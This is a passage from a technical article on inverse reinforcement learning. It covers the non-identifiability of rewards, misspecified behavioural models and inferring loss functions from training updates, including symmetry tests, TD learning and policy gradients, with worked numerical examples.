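where c is the length of the added instructions. The bound holds however complicated the person is. Similar reasoning applies to negation. Since negating twice restores the original, (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c.

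The last premise is that the intended pair is well above the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

- **Detail about mistakes.** An intended pair has to specify how far a person falls short in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The pair must get the size of each such effect right. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no such detail, because under them nobody ever falls short.
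- **Choices that behaviour does not settle.** Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles is rational. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. A specific pair must include a decision on all such matters.
- **A long record of failure.** Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and have not found one.

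### How well the argument holds up

The conclusion depends on both the bound, which is proved, and the conjecture, which is not. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. If c is 10 bits and the intended pair is the simplest, the prior can favour it over a given degenerate pair by about 1,000 to 1. In that case, a degenerate pair can be nearly the simplest and still be unlikely. Negation is a harder case, because the choice of language may decide which pair is shorter. In a language whose basic operation is minimisation, the pair with the wrong sign may have the shorter program.

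An earlier draft assumed that the extra information in the intended pair exceeded a fixed multiple of the constant. The NeurIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification, and pointed out that the constant might be large because it had to satisfy several inequalities at once. After the authors' response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The later text replaces the numerical assumption with the conjecture.

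Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can express the wrapping and negating steps briefly, as most ordinary languages can. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. But the designer of a language that favors the intended pair would already have to know that pair, so the language wouldn't help anyone find it.

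A more serious objection is that the simplest way to generate the policy might be through the intended pair. If people's brains compute plans from something like a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain that planner and that reward as parts. Any program for a degenerate pair would then have to include the intended pair first, which would make it slightly longer. Human behaviour is itself very complex, so the complexity of the intended pair does not answer this objection unless the pair needs information beyond the policy. The argument about unsettled choices addresses this point, but a critic can reply that a short program may happen to settle those choices. The long search for a simple method is some evidence that no such program exists, but people also searched for a long time before solving many other problems.

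Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would not count against the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple would still allow a zero reward or a greedy planner, since both are about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still admit hybrids, such as an agent that is indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the rest.

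### Evidence and assumptions from elsewhere

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that evidence from inside the agent could help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation.

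An observer could tell them apart by looking at her algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the observer knows that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. The label isn't enough to establish this, because labels in a program may be misleading and a brain has none.

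People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as rational and which wants are likely, and did not learn these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough, with data supplying the rest. Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, because many human mistakes are systematic, and assuming only simplicity is too weak.

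### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming a behavioural model in advance. The model will be wrong to some degree, at least when the agent is a person, so it matters whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate suppose that the observer assumes a model f while the behaviour comes from a different model g. The observer then infers a reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. They call f robust to this error if every such R₁ is equivalent to R₂ for the observer's purpose. They also require that f can produce every behaviour that g can, and that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct.

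An observer who uses the Boltzmann model can still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly if the assumed β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. In the two-state world, an agent with β = 1 and a value gap of 1.9 leaves B on about 13% of visits. An observer who assumes β = 2 infers a gap of 0.95. All the inferred rewards are half their true size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

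If the observer needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates more error. It gives the right answer for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model in which the agent always acts optimally tolerates no error, because an observer who uses it infers a reward that makes even the agent's mistakes optimal.

Errors about the discount factor are more surprising. Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping is invisible under a behavioural model, then no error in γ is small enough to be safe, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. Let the agent's true reward be the original one plus shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1,000:

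R + 0.89Φ(s') − Φ(s) = R + [0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s').

Shaping doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so it goes to B and usually stays there, and the observer concludes that B is better. But for anyone who plans with γ = 0.9, only the bracket is harmless shaping. The last term is a penalty of 10 for every step that ends in B, which far outweighs the reward of 1 for staying there, so the true reward favours A. Planning with 0.89 instead does not help the observer, because some of the rewards that fit the behaviour at 0.9 have the same defect at 0.89.

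Assuming the wrong transition dynamics causes the same problem through redistribution, because rewards and penalties that cancel at the assumed success rate do not cancel at the true one. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting errors on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank policies identically, to 1, the greatest possible distance. They cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 for either kind of mistake, however slight.

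These are worst cases, and the discount example needs a potential a thousand times the size of the original reward. Skalse and Abate's result about small errors in the observed policy is also a worst case. With β = 1, a reward of 0.001 for staying in B makes the agent leave on 49.95% of visits, and a penalty of 0.001 makes it leave on 50.02%, so a tiny error in estimating this rate reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on such near-zero rewards, which an observer could reasonably exclude. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

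Sometimes the assumed model has the wrong form, and no value of γ would correct it. Standard IRL assumes exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural studies suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, the benefit one step later is worth 30, and going home is worth 0. With k = 1, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

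An agent that reconsiders at every step buys the membership and never uses it. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and optimal choice, and who knows that going home is worth 0, would have to conclude that buying a membership is not a cost. Every other kind of discounting can produce such reversals. "Optimal" then has more than one possible meaning, since the agent might stick to its first plan, keep changing its mind, or foresee the change and go straight home. Skalse and Abate build three behavioural models for agents that discount non-exponentially, and find that behaviour does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the observer has the right model of the agent.

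### Bounds in place of a behavioural model

An observer can also assume less about the agent and accept a set of rewards instead of a single one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators. The observer sets a bound ε for each demonstrator and assumes that the demonstrator's return is at most ε below the best possible return. The observer then keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators meet their bounds.

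A bound on how far the agent falls short of the best possible return is a weak assumption about rationality, but it can be enough to separate a reward from its negation. The policy that earned 7 out of a possible 9 falls short by 2 under the original reward and by 7 under the negated one. A bound of 4 therefore admits only the original reward, while a bound of 7 admits both. Because the two shortfalls add up to the range of possible returns, any bound below half the range excludes at least one of the two rewards. However, the bound cannot be inferred from behaviour, so it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

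Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that, with rewards scaled to be non-negative and sum to 1, the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound ε is less than the (discounted) share of time it spends on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. If earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 40% of its time on others, a bound below 0.02 is sufficient.

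They also show that the observer can recover the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal even if no demonstrator behaves almost ideally. For this to work, at least one demonstrator's bound must exclude each seriously wrong reward, which requires varied demonstrators and bounds close to their true shortfalls. Two standard methods can have errors that stay above a fixed level on data where the feasible set's guaranteed error is arbitrarily small. One uses the declared bounds to set a noise level for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of demonstrators. Tests in a grid world and in fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

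The guarantees depend on the declared bounds being true. If a demonstrator is worse than its bound allows, the method may discard the correct reward. Looser bounds make this less likely but exclude fewer rewards. A reward that is the same for every state and action always remains feasible, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Ng and Russell found this degeneracy with the zero reward, and Kim and colleagues need further criteria to avoid choosing a constant reward.

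In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) calculate the loss from each decision the observer could make under the least favourable feasible reward, then pick the decision with the smallest such loss. This avoids choosing an arbitrary reward from the set. The smallest loss indicates how much the remaining ambiguity matters for the task. If it is small, the observer can act without knowing the reward. If it is too large, no choice is safe in the worst case, and the observer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

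## Treating a training run as the observed agent

So far the agent has been a robot or a person acting in an environment. A training run also fits this description if we treat the model's parameters as its state and each update as an action.

### Parameters as states, updates as actions

Researchers who automate the design of training algorithms already use this correspondence. Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, describe an optimisation algorithm as a policy. The state consists of the current location and the gradients and loss values seen so far. The action is the step, and the cost of a state is the loss at its current location. Gradient descent is a policy that uses only the current gradient. *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017) applies the same scheme to neural networks. In both papers the losses are known and the aim is to find a better policy. Someone who watches an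 undocumented run has the inverse problem of inferring the loss from the updates.

| In IRL | In a training run |
| --- | --- |
| State s | Parameters θ, with any running memory the update rule keeps |
| Action a | Update Δ |
| Transition dynamics | θ' = θ + Δ |
| Policy | Update field |
| Reward | A reward for each update, built from the loss L |
| Planner | Update rule |

The observer knows the transition dynamics exactly, since adding Δ to θ always gives θ + Δ. Each update therefore has only one possible outcome, which rules out redistribution.

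Random batches of data make the updates vary, but this randomness belongs to the policy because it affects which update happens, not where that update leads. It is less informative than a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes, because updates that vary a lot from batch to batch may only mean that the data vary a lot.

As in IRL, the observer must assume a behavioural model. Gradient ascent on −L makes the same updates as gradient descent on L, so the observer cannot infer even the sign of the loss from the updates alone. Knowing whether the process ascends or descends is still not enough, because the inferred objective also depends on how far ahead the process optimises.

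### If the process looks far ahead

Suppose each update earns a reward, and the process chooses updates to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over the rest of the run. Potential shaping then works as it did for the robot. The potential Φ can be any function of the parameters, even the loss, as long as it stays bounded over the parameter values the run can reach.

A natural reward for an update is the improvement it brings, L(θ) − L(θ'). *Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations* (2016) defines the reward of an optimisation algorithm this way. Adding the shaping term with Φ = L gives

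L(θ) − L(θ') + γL(θ') − L(θ) = −(1 − γ)L(θ').

Rewarding progress is therefore equivalent to penalizing the loss after each step, multiplied by 1 − γ. That seems reasonable, since both favor reaching a low loss early.

Now put a discount on the second term, so that an update earns L(θ) − γL(θ'). With γ close to 1 this is almost the same number as the improvement. But the same shaping term now gives

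L(θ) − γL(θ') + γL(θ') − L(θ) = 0.

A reward that looks like a payment for progress is equivalent to no reward at all. To see how, take the loss (θ − 3)² with γ = 0.9 and a run that starts at θ = 0, where the loss is 9. One process never moves, and another jumps straight to 3 and stays there. Their total discounted rewards are:

| Reward for each update | Never moves | Jumps to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
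| L(θ) − L(θ') | 0 | 9 |
| −(1 − γ)L(θ') | −9 | 0 |
| L(θ) − γL(θ') | 9 | 9 |

The rewards in the top two rows give different totals, but jumping is better by 9 under both. In the bottom row, the process that never moves earns 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 at every step, which adds up to 9. The process that jumps earns 9 at once and nothing afterwards. Every other run that stays within a bounded region also earns 9 in total, so under this reward no update is better than any other.

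The argument holds even if Φ is not the loss that the process is actually reducing. For any unrelated loss M, an observer can add γM(θ') − M(θ) to the reward, and no update will be evidence against the new reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove a converse in *Calculus on MDPs*. If the agent can control which next state it reaches, as a training run does by choosing Δ, then shaping terms with bounded potentials are the only rewards that can be added to every reward without changing which policies are optimal.

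The requirement that Φ be bounded matters more when the states are parameters than when they are rooms. The loss (θ − 3)² has no upper limit, so if θ moved away from 3 fast enough, the last term of the telescoping sum would grow instead of vanishing. The equivalence holds only if no possible run moves θ away that fast.

An observer could avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the parameters after the update. Two such rewards can differ by shaping only if γΦ(θ') − Φ(θ) does not depend on θ, which means Φ is constant. But the assumption excludes the improvement reward, and the observer cannot confirm from the updates that the assumption is right.

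### If the process looks one step ahead

With γ = 0, the shaping term γΦ(θ') − Φ(θ) becomes −Φ(θ). This is the same for every update available at θ, so it still does not affect which update the process chooses, but it no longer obscures any information about the loss.

To see why, write gradient descent as a choice. At each θ, the rule picks the Δ that minimises

⟨∇L(θ), Δ⟩ + |Δ|²/(2α).

The first term predicts how much a small step will change the loss by multiplying each slope by the change in that parameter and adding up the results. The second term penalises long steps. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives ∇L(θ) + Δ/α = 0, so Δ = −α∇L(θ), which is the gradient descent update.

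An observer who knows α can therefore divide the update by −α to get the gradient. In the running example, with α = 0.1, the step from 0 to 0.6 gives a gradient of −6, the true slope of (θ − 3)² at 0. Subtracting Φ(θ) from the reward does not change the update because Φ(θ) does not contain Δ. Adding Φ to the loss would change the update by −α∇Φ(θ), which the observer would see wherever ∇Φ(θ) is nonzero.

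The direction of a step shows which way the loss decreases, and its length shows how steeply. A Boltzmann-rational agent gives similar information through how often it makes mistakes. Inferring the steepness requires knowing the learning rate α, because doubling the loss and halving α leaves every update unchanged. Without α, the observer can recover the loss only up to a positive scale factor.

Adding up the gradients along a path gives the difference in loss between its ends:

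L(θ_b) − L(θ_a) = ∫ ∇L · dθ.

In one dimension, an update field of −0.2(θ − 3) gives slopes of 2(θ − 3), and integrating from 3 gives (θ − 3)². An observer who knows the updates throughout a connected region can integrate between any two points in it, so the loss is identifiable there up to a constant. If the observer knows the updates in two separate regions, each region has its own constant, so the observer cannot tell which contains the lower minimum.

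Jenner and colleagues treat the discounted return as a line integral and shaping as a kind of gradient. Shaping is invisible in their setting because its integral does not depend on the route. The same property helps the one-step observer, who can integrate along any route where the gradients are known.

Gradient descent fits the one-step reading because each update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current parameters. With small steps, it will not increase the loss temporarily to reach a lower minimum. Adding momentum makes the update depend on past gradients as well, but still not on future ones.

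Li and Malik trained an optimiser that looks ahead. They trained a neural network to minimise the loss summed over 40 steps. It chose each step from the gradients and loss changes of the previous 25, so dividing a step by −α would not give the gradient. On 100 new logistic regression problems (fitting a simple classifier), it did better than gradient descent, momentum and another standard method at almost every iteration.

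Assuming the wrong horizon can give a wrong loss that fits perfectly. Suppose a process with γ = 0.9 pays 0.35(θ' − 3)² + Δ²/(2α) at each step, again with α = 0.1, and minimises the discounted total. Write x for θ − 3. If the process always moves from x to 0.8x, each step costs 0.424x² and the next one counts for 0.576 times as much, so the total is 0.424x²/(1 − 0.576) = x². The best next position x' must then minimise

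0.35x'² + 5(x' − x)² + 0.9x'²,

and the minimum is at x' = 0.8x, as assumed. Gradient descent on (θ − 3)² also moves from x to 0.8x. The two processes make identical updates from every starting point, but one has a loss of (θ − 3)² and the other 0.35(θ − 3)².

With a single parameter, the error only rescales the inferred loss, but with two it also changes the loss's shape. Gradient descent on x² + 2.5y² makes the same updates as a process with γ = 0.9 and a loss of 0.35x² + 2.75y². On the one-step reading, y matters 2.5 times as much as x, and on the far-sighted reading, almost 8 times as much.

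The shaping theorem concerns optimal policies, and an update rule need not be optimal for anything, so the theorem should not be applied to every update rule. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar limit for models that learn from a shaped reward. For some standard algorithms, shaping affects learning in the same way as changing the starting values, but this equivalence does not extend to arbitrary learning rules.

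### What a single run leaves open

An observer who knows that the update rule is gradient descent, and knows the learning rate α, still needs updates from throughout a region of parameter space to infer the objective there, but a single training run provides them only along one path.

Two different losses can produce the same training run. With parameters x and y, the loss ½(x² + y²) is a bowl, and ½(x² − y²) is a saddle, which curves up along x and down along y. Their gradients are (x, y) and (x, −y). If a run starts at (1, 0), both gradients are (x, 0), so y stays at zero. With α = 0.1, the run goes to (0.9, 0), then (0.81, 0), and on towards (0, 0) under either loss. That point minimizes the first loss, but the second loss falls without limit from there as y moves away from zero in either direction.

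The record is enough to estimate how much the loss fell. Each update lowers the loss by about |Δ|²/α, which adds up to 0.53 over the run, close to the true figure of 0.5 for both losses. But the record does not determine the loss off the path, because adding y² times any smooth function of x and y changes neither the loss nor its gradient on the path, where y = 0.

Because the steps are finite, the updates also don't determine the loss between the points the run visits. The run on (θ − 3)² moves from 0.6 to 1.08, and a ridge in the loss between those points would not change the updates as long as the slopes at both points stayed the same.

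Saved checkpoints are usually many training steps apart. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) estimates the missing steps for AdamW, a widely used rule that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the update for each parameter. The exact update direction, which is not the gradient, can be calculated from two consecutive states, the learning rate and the rate at which AdamW shrinks the weights. Public checkpoints are too sparse for this, so the paper fits a smooth curve through them. The method was tested on the paper's own training runs, using only every 250th, 500th or 1,000th state, before it was applied to Pythia, a family of open language models. A systematic underestimate of 6–8% remained.

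In the saddle example, another run starting at (1, 0.01) distinguishes the bowl from the saddle after one step. That step takes y to 0.009 in the bowl and 0.011 on the saddle. After 50 steps, y is about 0.00005 in the bowl and 1.17 on the saddle. Noise can also distinguish them within a single run, because any small push away from y = 0 shrinks in the bowl and grows on the saddle.

Observing more training runs does not remove the ambiguity caused by shaping. More runs can reveal the update at more values of θ, but if the process looks far ahead, even knowing the update at every possible θ would not determine its objective. The observer would be in the same position as Cao and colleagues' observer, who knows the policy perfectly and still cannot determine the value function.

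### Recovering the loss from many runs

*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) gives a method for reconstructing the loss from observed runs of learners that do follow the gradient. A sequence of learners all optimise the same function, each starting at a random point and taking a limited number of noisy gradient steps. The observer sees the parameters at every step and knows q, the probability density of the starting points, but not the learners' step size α. Krishnamurthy and Yin call this adaptive IRL because the observer works while the learners are still learning. They write the function as a reward to be maximised, but it is a function of the parameters, so it corresponds to −L here.

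The method builds on Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient downhill while adding random noise. In the long run, the position of a point moving this way has a density proportional to exp(−βL), where β sets how strongly the density concentrates where the loss is low. An observer who could run such a process could estimate this density by recording how often the point visits each place, then take minus its logarithm to get βL plus a constant.

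Running it normally requires the gradient at the point's current position, z. The observer has gradients only where the learners happen to be. A later book-length treatment, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), calls such an observer passive, because it cannot specify where the gradients are evaluated. Krishnamurthy and Yin's solution is to weight each observed gradient by its distance from z. From two consecutive parameter settings, the observer computes h = (θ_next − θ)/μ, where μ is the observer's own step size, and then updates z:

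z_next = z + μ[½K(θ − z)h + ∇q(z)]q(z) + √μ q(z)w.

Here w is fresh random noise, and the kernel K is large when θ is close to z and small otherwise. Few gradients come from places where learners rarely start, so the factor q(z) reduces the noise there to match, and the ∇q(z) term corrects for noise that varies from place to place. These corrections keep the distribution of starting points out of the long-run density, which is proportional to exp(−βL) with β = α/μ. Since α is unknown, the observer recovers the loss up to scale and a constant, as in the one-step argument.

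Restarts are essential because a learner that is never restarted settles near a minimum, where its gradients are close to zero, and may never visit the rest of the space. The theorem requires a starting density that is positive everywhere. It shows that as μ shrinks, the path of z approaches a continuous random process. A short calculation then shows that the long-run density of this process is exp(−βL) when the kernel is very narrow. The proof also treats the learners' positions as if they came from the starting density, which is reasonable for short runs with small steps, but a normal training run moves far from where it began.

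In the simplest of three experiments, the function had two parameters and two peaks. The observer watched 100,000 learners for 100 steps each. For each parameter, Krishnamurthy and Yin compared the reconstructed distribution with one from ordinary Langevin dynamics, run with access to the gradients. The differences were 0.012 and 0.020, on a scale where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they do not overlap.

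A logistic regression model with 124 parameters was much harder. In so many dimensions, almost no observed gradient is close to z, so the basic method would take far too long. A modified version, which works without knowledge of q, averages 100 gradients at a time and gives the nearest ones more weight. It did about as well as an observer who could request gradients near z. But the comparison was made separately for each parameter, so it doesn't show whether the method recovered how parameters jointly affect the loss. The logistic loss also has a single minimum, unlike the loss of a large neural network.

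The remaining experiment used a policy-gradient learner in a two-state, two-action environment with a limit on average cost. The method reproduced the curved ridge of high values near that limit. It reconstructed the learner's overall objective as a function of the policy, but not the rewards inside that objective.

These results describe a limit of ever smaller steps. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after a finite number of steps. They measure the distance between the distribution of z and the target by how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. After k steps of size μ, the bound scales as

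kμ√μ + exp(−kμ).

The exponential term shrinks as the influence of z's starting point fades, while the other term is the accumulated error from taking finite steps. The observer can bring both arbitrarily close to zero by making kμ large and then μ small. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the total error of the reconstructed loss on a bounded region can be arbitrarily small if the observer collects enough samples and tunes the method suitably.

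The conditions show what kind of learner is easy to observe. In Snow and Krishnamurthy's main model, a learner restarts whenever its gradient falls below a threshold, because tiny gradients provide almost no information. The bound grows without limit as the threshold approaches zero, where the learner never restarts. More random movement improves the bound by exploring more of the space, but learners that stray too far from z contribute little to it. Many machines training in parallel on the same loss could replace the sequential restarts, if the observer processed their records in turn.

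The upper bound on the data needed also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, though the experiment with 124 parameters suggests that easy losses may need much less. Still, the method's guarantees apply to an observer with many short runs spread across the space, while a developer typically trains a large model once from one starting point.

*Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) replaces the kernel with Malliavin calculus, which measures how a random path responds to changes in the noise that drives it. The observer wants the average gradient over learners that pass exactly through z, but in a continuous space the probability of hitting any given point is zero. A kernel averages over learners that pass near z instead, which discards most of the data. Malliavin calculus turns the exact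 average into a ratio of two ordinary averages over all the learners' paths. The error then shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of paths, and the observer doesn't have to choose a kernel width.

In this version, the observer needs the first and second derivatives of the loss along every path as well as checkpoints, and the learners must add noise of a known form to their steps. Krishnamurthy and Snow tested it on a loss with one parameter, x⁴/4 + x²/2. With 5,000 simulated paths, the estimated gradients followed the true ones between −1 and 1 with a slight bias, and the reconstructed loss closely matched the true one up to a constant. In one dimension, though, a continuous path from −1 to 1 passes through every point between them, so an observer could have read the gradients directly from the data. The test does not cover high dimensions, where the method would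 be most useful because paths almost never pass near a chosen point.

All of these methods assume the one-step reading. If the kernel method were applied to the far-sighted process whose loss is 0.35x² + 2.75y², it would return x² + 2.5y² up to scale. Observing more runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

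## Updates that follow no loss function

In IRL, some reward always fits the behaviour. The zero reward fits an agent assumed to be optimal, for example, and (1/β) log π fits one assumed to be entropy-regularised. A reward function can be fitted to a robot that chooses its moves by rolling a die as easily as to one built to reach the kitchen, so a perfect fit is no evidence that an agent has a goal.

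The claim that a training process follows the gradient of some loss is easier to refute, because the updates can contradict it.

### The symmetry test

Suppose an update field u equals −α∇L for some smooth loss L. If the observer nudges parameter j, the update to parameter i changes at a rate of −α times the second derivative of L in i and j. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so for every pair of parameters

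∂u_i/∂θ_j = ∂u_j/∂θ_i.

The condition means that the Jacobian of the field, which is the table of all these rates, must be symmetric. Conversely, in a region without holes, a smooth field with a symmetric Jacobian is the gradient of some function. With one parameter, there are no rates to compare, so every continuous field is a gradient. With n parameters, symmetry imposes n(n − 1)/2 conditions.

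A process whose update at (x, y) is α times (−x − y, x − y) does not follow the plain gradient of any loss. The first component changes with y at a rate of −α and the second changes with x at a rate of +α, but in a gradient field these rates would be equal. The updates can still lower x² + y² at every step. With α = 0.1, the process moves from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), which lowers x² + y² from 1 to 0.82. Each step from any other point lowers it by the same 18%, so the run spirals into the origin.

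An observer who divided these updates by −α and integrated them to recover a loss would get contradictory answers. Integrating from (1, 0) to (0, 1) through the origin gives the same loss at both points, while a path through (1, 1) gives a loss that is 2 lower at (0, 1).

The test depends on the measure of distance between parameters. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that any continuous rule that steadily lowers some function is gradient descent on that function under a suitable measure.

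A record of one run can't show that the updates follow no loss function, because checkpoints at distinct points give only one gradient each, and some smooth loss always has those gradients at those points. To test whether the updates follow a gradient, an observer needs the average update at one point and at two nearby points, displaced from it in directions v and w, and has to assume that the average update changes smoothly between them. If the updates do follow a gradient, moving along v changes the w-component of the update by as much as moving the same distance along w changes the v-component. A clear mismatch refutes the claim that they follow a gradient, but matches can't prove it because other directions remain unchecked.

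The test can refute a claim only because it assumes gradient descent as the behavioural model. If the process may choose its updates to maximise any reward, then every update field u is optimal for some reward, namely −|Δ − u(θ)|², where Δ is the update chosen at parameters θ. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner. Narrow claims can also be refuted in IRL, as the state-only reward was in the two-state world.

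### What behaviour hides and updates show

Potential shaping, which Jenner and colleagues treat as a gradient, has its own version of the test. It takes the difference between the discounted rewards of two two-step routes with the same start and end. In the two-state world, an agent can get from A to B in two steps by waiting and then moving, or by moving and then staying. The original reward gives these routes 0 and 0.9, while the shaped reward gives them 8.1 and 9. The difference is 0.9 in both cases because the amount that shaping adds depends only on the start and end states, which the routes share.

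Jenner and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states, every reward is the sum of a shaping term and a remainder in which the reward flowing out of each state equals the discounted reward flowing in. The split is unique once each state and transition has a weight. With equal weights, the original and shaped rewards have the same remainder, which is about 0.75 for staying in B and between −0.28 and −0.22 for every other step. This remainder is a convenient representative of the equivalence class, but nothing suggests it is the agent's actual reward.

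In an environment, behaviour reflects only the non-gradient part of a reward, so the gradient part cannot be inferred from behaviour. Under gradient descent in parameter space, by contrast, the updates show the gradient of the loss. If the updates also had a non-gradient part, no loss function would fit them.

In the spiral example, the part (−x, −y) descends ½(x² + y²) and the part (−y, x) circles the origin. This split isn't unique on an open plane, so ½(x² + y²) isn't the only candidate for the loss that the process nearly follows. For example, the field (x, −y) is a gradient, and its inflow also balances its outflow everywhere, so it can be added to either part and subtracted from the other. Even an observer who knew the whole update field would need a further convention to choose a nearest loss.

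### Temporal-difference learning

Standard RL algorithms include updates that fail the test. Many RL systems estimate a value function with temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a step from s to s' with reward r, the basic version changes the parameters by

α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]∇V(s),

which moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s'). It looks like gradient descent on a squared error. However, the target r + γV(s') also depends on the parameters, and the update treats it as fixed.

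Barnard showed in 1993 that TD learning does not follow the gradient of any function. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) gives a short argument for estimates that are linear in the parameters. The average update is then a matrix times the distance from the solution, and this matrix need not be symmetric, as it would have to be if the update were a gradient.

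Whether TD has a loss can depend on how the agent moves. Suppose an agent always walks from room A to B to C and back to A, with γ = 0.9 and one parameter for the value of each room. A third of the updates go to each room. The average update to V(A) is (α/3)(r + 0.9V(B) − V(A)), so it changes with V(B) at a rate of 0.3α. If the updates followed a gradient, the update to V(B) would change with V(A) at the same rate, but it doesn't depend on V(A) at all. If the agent instead walked from A to B as often as from B to A, and likewise for the other pairs, the rates would match and TD would follow a gradient.

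TD with linear estimates still converges under standard conditions. Liu and Olshevsky explain this by showing that the average update is a "gradient splitting" of a quadratic function, meaning its matrix has the same symmetric part as that of the quadratic's gradient but may differ from it by a rotation. The spiral field is related to x² + y² in the same way. For basic TD, the quadratic is a weighted sum of the mean squared error of the values and half the mean squared change in error from one state to the next. The rotation doesn't affect progress towards the solution, so convergence proofs for gradient descent apply almost unchanged.

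With nonlinear estimates, such as neural networks, TD can diverge. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) therefore judges stability from the Jacobian J, requiring vᵀJv to be negative for every direction v. The spiral field meets this condition, but for nonlinear TD vᵀJv can be arbitrarily large and positive, depending on the environment and the network. Some later variants, including GTD2 and TDC, start from an explicit objective. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes several of these variants and also concludes that linear TD follows no gradient. An observer who knows only that a run learned a value function therefore can't tell whether its updates followed a loss.

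### Policy gradients without the outer discount

The name "policy gradient" suggests that these methods at least must follow a gradient. For the discounted return, the true gradient is the average of

Σ_t γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t)∇log π(a_t | s_t).

Many policy gradient implementations keep the discount inside Q but drop the outer factor γᵗ. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

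Episodes in their counterexample last at most two steps. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent has a separate parameter for each state, and p and q are its probabilities of choosing the better action in the first and second states. The discounted return is γpq, so both components of the true gradient contain a factor γ. Dropping the outer discount removes this factor from the second component only. When p and q are both ½ and γ = 0.9, the two rates that should match are 0.056 and 0.0625. They differ for every γ below 1, whatever the parameter values.

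The update in this example still raises the return, but in another example from the same paper it lowers the return as far as possible. The agent has one parameter, so it chooses action a₁ with the same probability p in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, the reward is 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. In the second, it is −2 for a₁ and 2 for a₂, but a₁ then leads to a reward of 100 and a₂ to a reward of −100. The true gradient favours a₁ because only the first state's rewards count when γ = 0. Without the outer discount, the second state's immediate rewards count in full and outweigh the first state's. The average update is −2p(1 − p), so p falls towards zero, which is the worst possible policy with or without discounting.

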